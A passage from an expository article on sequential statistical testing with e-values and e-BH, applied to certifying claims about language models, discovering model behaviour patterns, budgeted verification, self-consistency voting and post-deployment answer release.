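He and colleagues applied the method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the first live trial, they registered each claim, its candidates and a predicted number of trials. The tests certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to 45,000 trials each, and every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a separate sample. The number of trials fell within the predicted 80% interval for 89% of the certified claims. Giving equal weight to each of the up to $10^{26}$ possible sets of heads would have taken a median of 3.4 times as many trials.

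Each certificate allowed a 5% chance of error on its own claim. Applying e-BH to all 224 registered claims, including one whose test never ran, keeps the expected share of false claims among the 220 certified ones below 5.1%.

### What a trial costs

The 220 certificates took 340,000 live trials, which is feasible because each trial is only a run of a model. Running a program on random inputs also takes little compute. He and colleagues point out that in experiments on brains, each trial may require another animal. Showing that a success rate of 95% exceeds 90% would then take about 180 animals. For a proposed drug or material, each trial may be a new laboratory measurement.

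Some candidates, such as answers to a mathematics problem, are either right or wrong and have no pass rate. Running the same fallible verifier on such an answer 1,000 times only shows how often that verifier accepts it. New evidence about whether the answer is right has to come from a better check, such as a formal proof or an expert's reading. One such check may be enough, but it can take hours.

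### Discovering how a model behaves

This approach suits the study of AI models' behaviour, because a model is easy to query again. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for patterns in the output of other models, in two text tasks and three image tasks. One text task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and one image task was to find situations in which a model draws mostly right-handed people.

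Madras and colleagues first tried five heuristics in which the agent simply judged which patterns were real. One involved asking the target model about its own behaviour, and another used an investigator agent that kept a research log. The researchers then tested each reported pattern on 100 further queries and counted it as confirmed if its p-value was 0.05 or less. They estimated the FDR from all the p-values together.

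They then used half of each heuristic's query budget to find patterns and the other half to test those patterns with new queries. They converted each p-value into an e-value and applied e-BH with a target false discovery rate of 10%.

| Method | FDR, text | Confirmed patterns, text | FDR, images | Confirmed patterns, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target model | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
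| Asking the target model, with e-BH | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent, with e-BH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| Bandit method, fixed limit on hypotheses | 1% | 4.4 | 0% | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

Across all heuristics and tasks, e-BH removed 36% of the confirmed patterns. It also did not always keep the false discovery rate below its target. On the handedness task, 29% of the patterns found by asking the target model were false even with e-BH. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were not properly testable. If a hypothesis is vague, two sets of queries can test different things, and the statistics cannot correct for that.

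The bandit methods in the last two rows combine searching and testing. After each batch of queries, the agent either continues testing an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one, and the evidence for each hypothesis accumulates as an e-process. However, the e-BH threshold depends on the number of hypotheses, which can grow as the agent searches. The simpler method sets the threshold using the largest number the budget allows. If the budget allows 60 and the agent tests only 20, every hypothesis needs three times as much evidence as it would with the actual number.

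Using the actual number of hypotheses can break the guarantee, because an agent might stop proposing them as soon as a false one gets a high e-value by chance. The threshold would then be lowest when the evidence is misleading. To limit this, DISCO, the method Madras and colleagues propose, stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a preset maximum (50 in these trials) or after a set number of batches (three). In its basic form, it also shows the agent that chooses hypotheses only a rough range for each e-value. It then adjusts the e-BH level for the remaining dependence.

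DISCO confirmed over 60% more patterns than the simpler bandit method, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. In these trials, the 10% bound had about a 3% chance of failing, so the overall FDR bound is closer to 13%. The measured rates were far below both figures.

A simpler rule accepted every hypothesis with an e-value of at least 10, without correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. It also did well on these tasks, with an FDR of about 1%. But its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were rare, just as a verifier accepts mostly wrong answers when right ones are rare.

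### Several requirements, one budget

A candidate often has to meet several requirements, some much more expensive to test than others. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify as many candidates as possible within a fixed budget. Each verifier has a known cost and gives a noisy score, and a candidate qualifies only if its average score exceeds the threshold on every requirement. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified candidate qualifies.

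The cost of certifying one requirement is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{2c}{\Delta^2},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a verifier call and $\Delta$ is how far the candidate's average score lies above the threshold. A margin of 0.3 at a cost of 1 gives 22, while a margin of 0.1 at a cost of 25 gives 5,000. The method estimates these costs as it goes and concentrates on the candidates that look cheapest to certify. As $\delta$ approaches zero, no method with the same guarantee can certify more candidates, except at certain borderline budgets.

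The simulations used 12 candidates, six of them good, and four requirements. Some bad candidates failed only the most expensive test. The method certified more good candidates than methods that spread the budget evenly or ignored costs.

Xue and colleagues also tested 100 GSM8K questions, with one solution to each from Qwen3-8B. They used three verifiers, each needing more compute than the last. The first checked that the solution contained a readable final answer, the second had Qwen3-8B solve the problem again and compared the two answers, and the third compared the answer with the majority answer from five new attempts. The cost-aware method again did best, including in how many correct answers it certified. But the guarantee is only that each verifier accepts the answer more than half of the time, so it mainly concerns whether Qwen3-8B gives the same answer consistently. Xue and colleagues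 state that a certified answer is not necessarily correct.

Their confidence bound is also inefficient for yes-or-no verdicts. With 100 candidates, three verifiers and $\delta$ = 0.02, even a verifier that always accepts must be called 171 times. An e-process that doubles with every acceptance would need only 13 calls, although a single rejection would reduce it permanently to zero.

### Drawing more samples and voting

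The easiest new evidence to get about an answer is another sample from the same model. Several methods certify when a self-consistency system can stop sampling. *CITE*, by Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), tests whether an answer fixed in advance is the one the model gives most often. It assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution.

The test compares the chosen answer with its closest rival by betting. Each appearance of the chosen answer multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$, and each appearance of the rival multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. Other answers leave it unchanged. The system must also rule out the possibility that an answer it hasn't seen yet is more common. After 100 samples at a 5% error level, CITE's bound on the probability of any unseen answer is 6.6%. The system stops when the wealth is high enough and the chosen answer is provably more common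 than any unseen answer.

On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified an answer from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. The answer must be fixed in advance, so a system testing its current leading answer should choose it from some samples and test it on new ones.

The earlier Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proposed in 2025, tracks whichever answer is currently most common, so no answer has to be fixed in advance. Ota and colleagues describe its requirement as stricter than CITE's, close to an outright majority. The difference is large when a model gives many different answers. In a simulation meant to resemble language model output, CITE certified the most common answer within 512 samples in 93% of runs. The older method did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

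Both methods certify a fact about the model, not that its answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. With the best choice of $\lambda$, CITE would need about 160 samples on average to correctly certify that the wrong answer is the most common. The right answer would have less than a 2% chance of winning a vote among that many samples, by a bound that Li and Long use.

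Li and Long sampled nine solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Wrong answers outvoted right ones on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems, and it never appeared on more than 20%. Models share many of their errors, which limits how much asking other models would help.

A certified system can still use voting. A team can bound how often the certified answers are wrong by grading them on a sample of prompts, as with any other best-of-N winner.

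### Feedback after deployment

Some systems keep receiving verdicts on their answers while in use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital whose question-answering model changes every week. A rule-based verifier checks the model's answers for wrong dosages and similar faults, and at most 5% of released answers may fail the check. A certificate based on answers from an earlier version would not cover the updated model.

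Like the monitor in the stress tests, the method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 confidence thresholds. It uses the most lenient threshold with enough evidence, and releases nothing if no threshold has enough. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the first certificate requires a wealth of about 490. At the largest bet the method allows, a threshold that releases everything would need 239 faultless answers in a row to be certified. Khosravi and Huo's betting rule is more cautious and would need about 2,240. With a 20% limit instead of 5%, their rule would need only about 100.

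The theorem applies at all times simultaneously, but it allows the failure rate to exceed the limit. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers and is multiplied by an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the excess after 1,000 releases would be about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5% limit. The theorem also assumes that lower confidence never means fewer failures and that the system changes only slowly between resets of the evidence.

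Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 streams of benchmark questions, 160 streams whose questions changed in deliberately difficult ways, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning. Of the ten methods compared, only theirs met its error criterion and kept releasing answers in every setting.

Like the earlier monitor, the method needs verdicts on withheld answers. An automatic check can supply them easily, but if its verdict is available before release, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails, and the certificate adds little. The certificate is more useful when verdicts arrive later, for example from a doctor's review, but then a doctor has to read even the answers that no patient receives.
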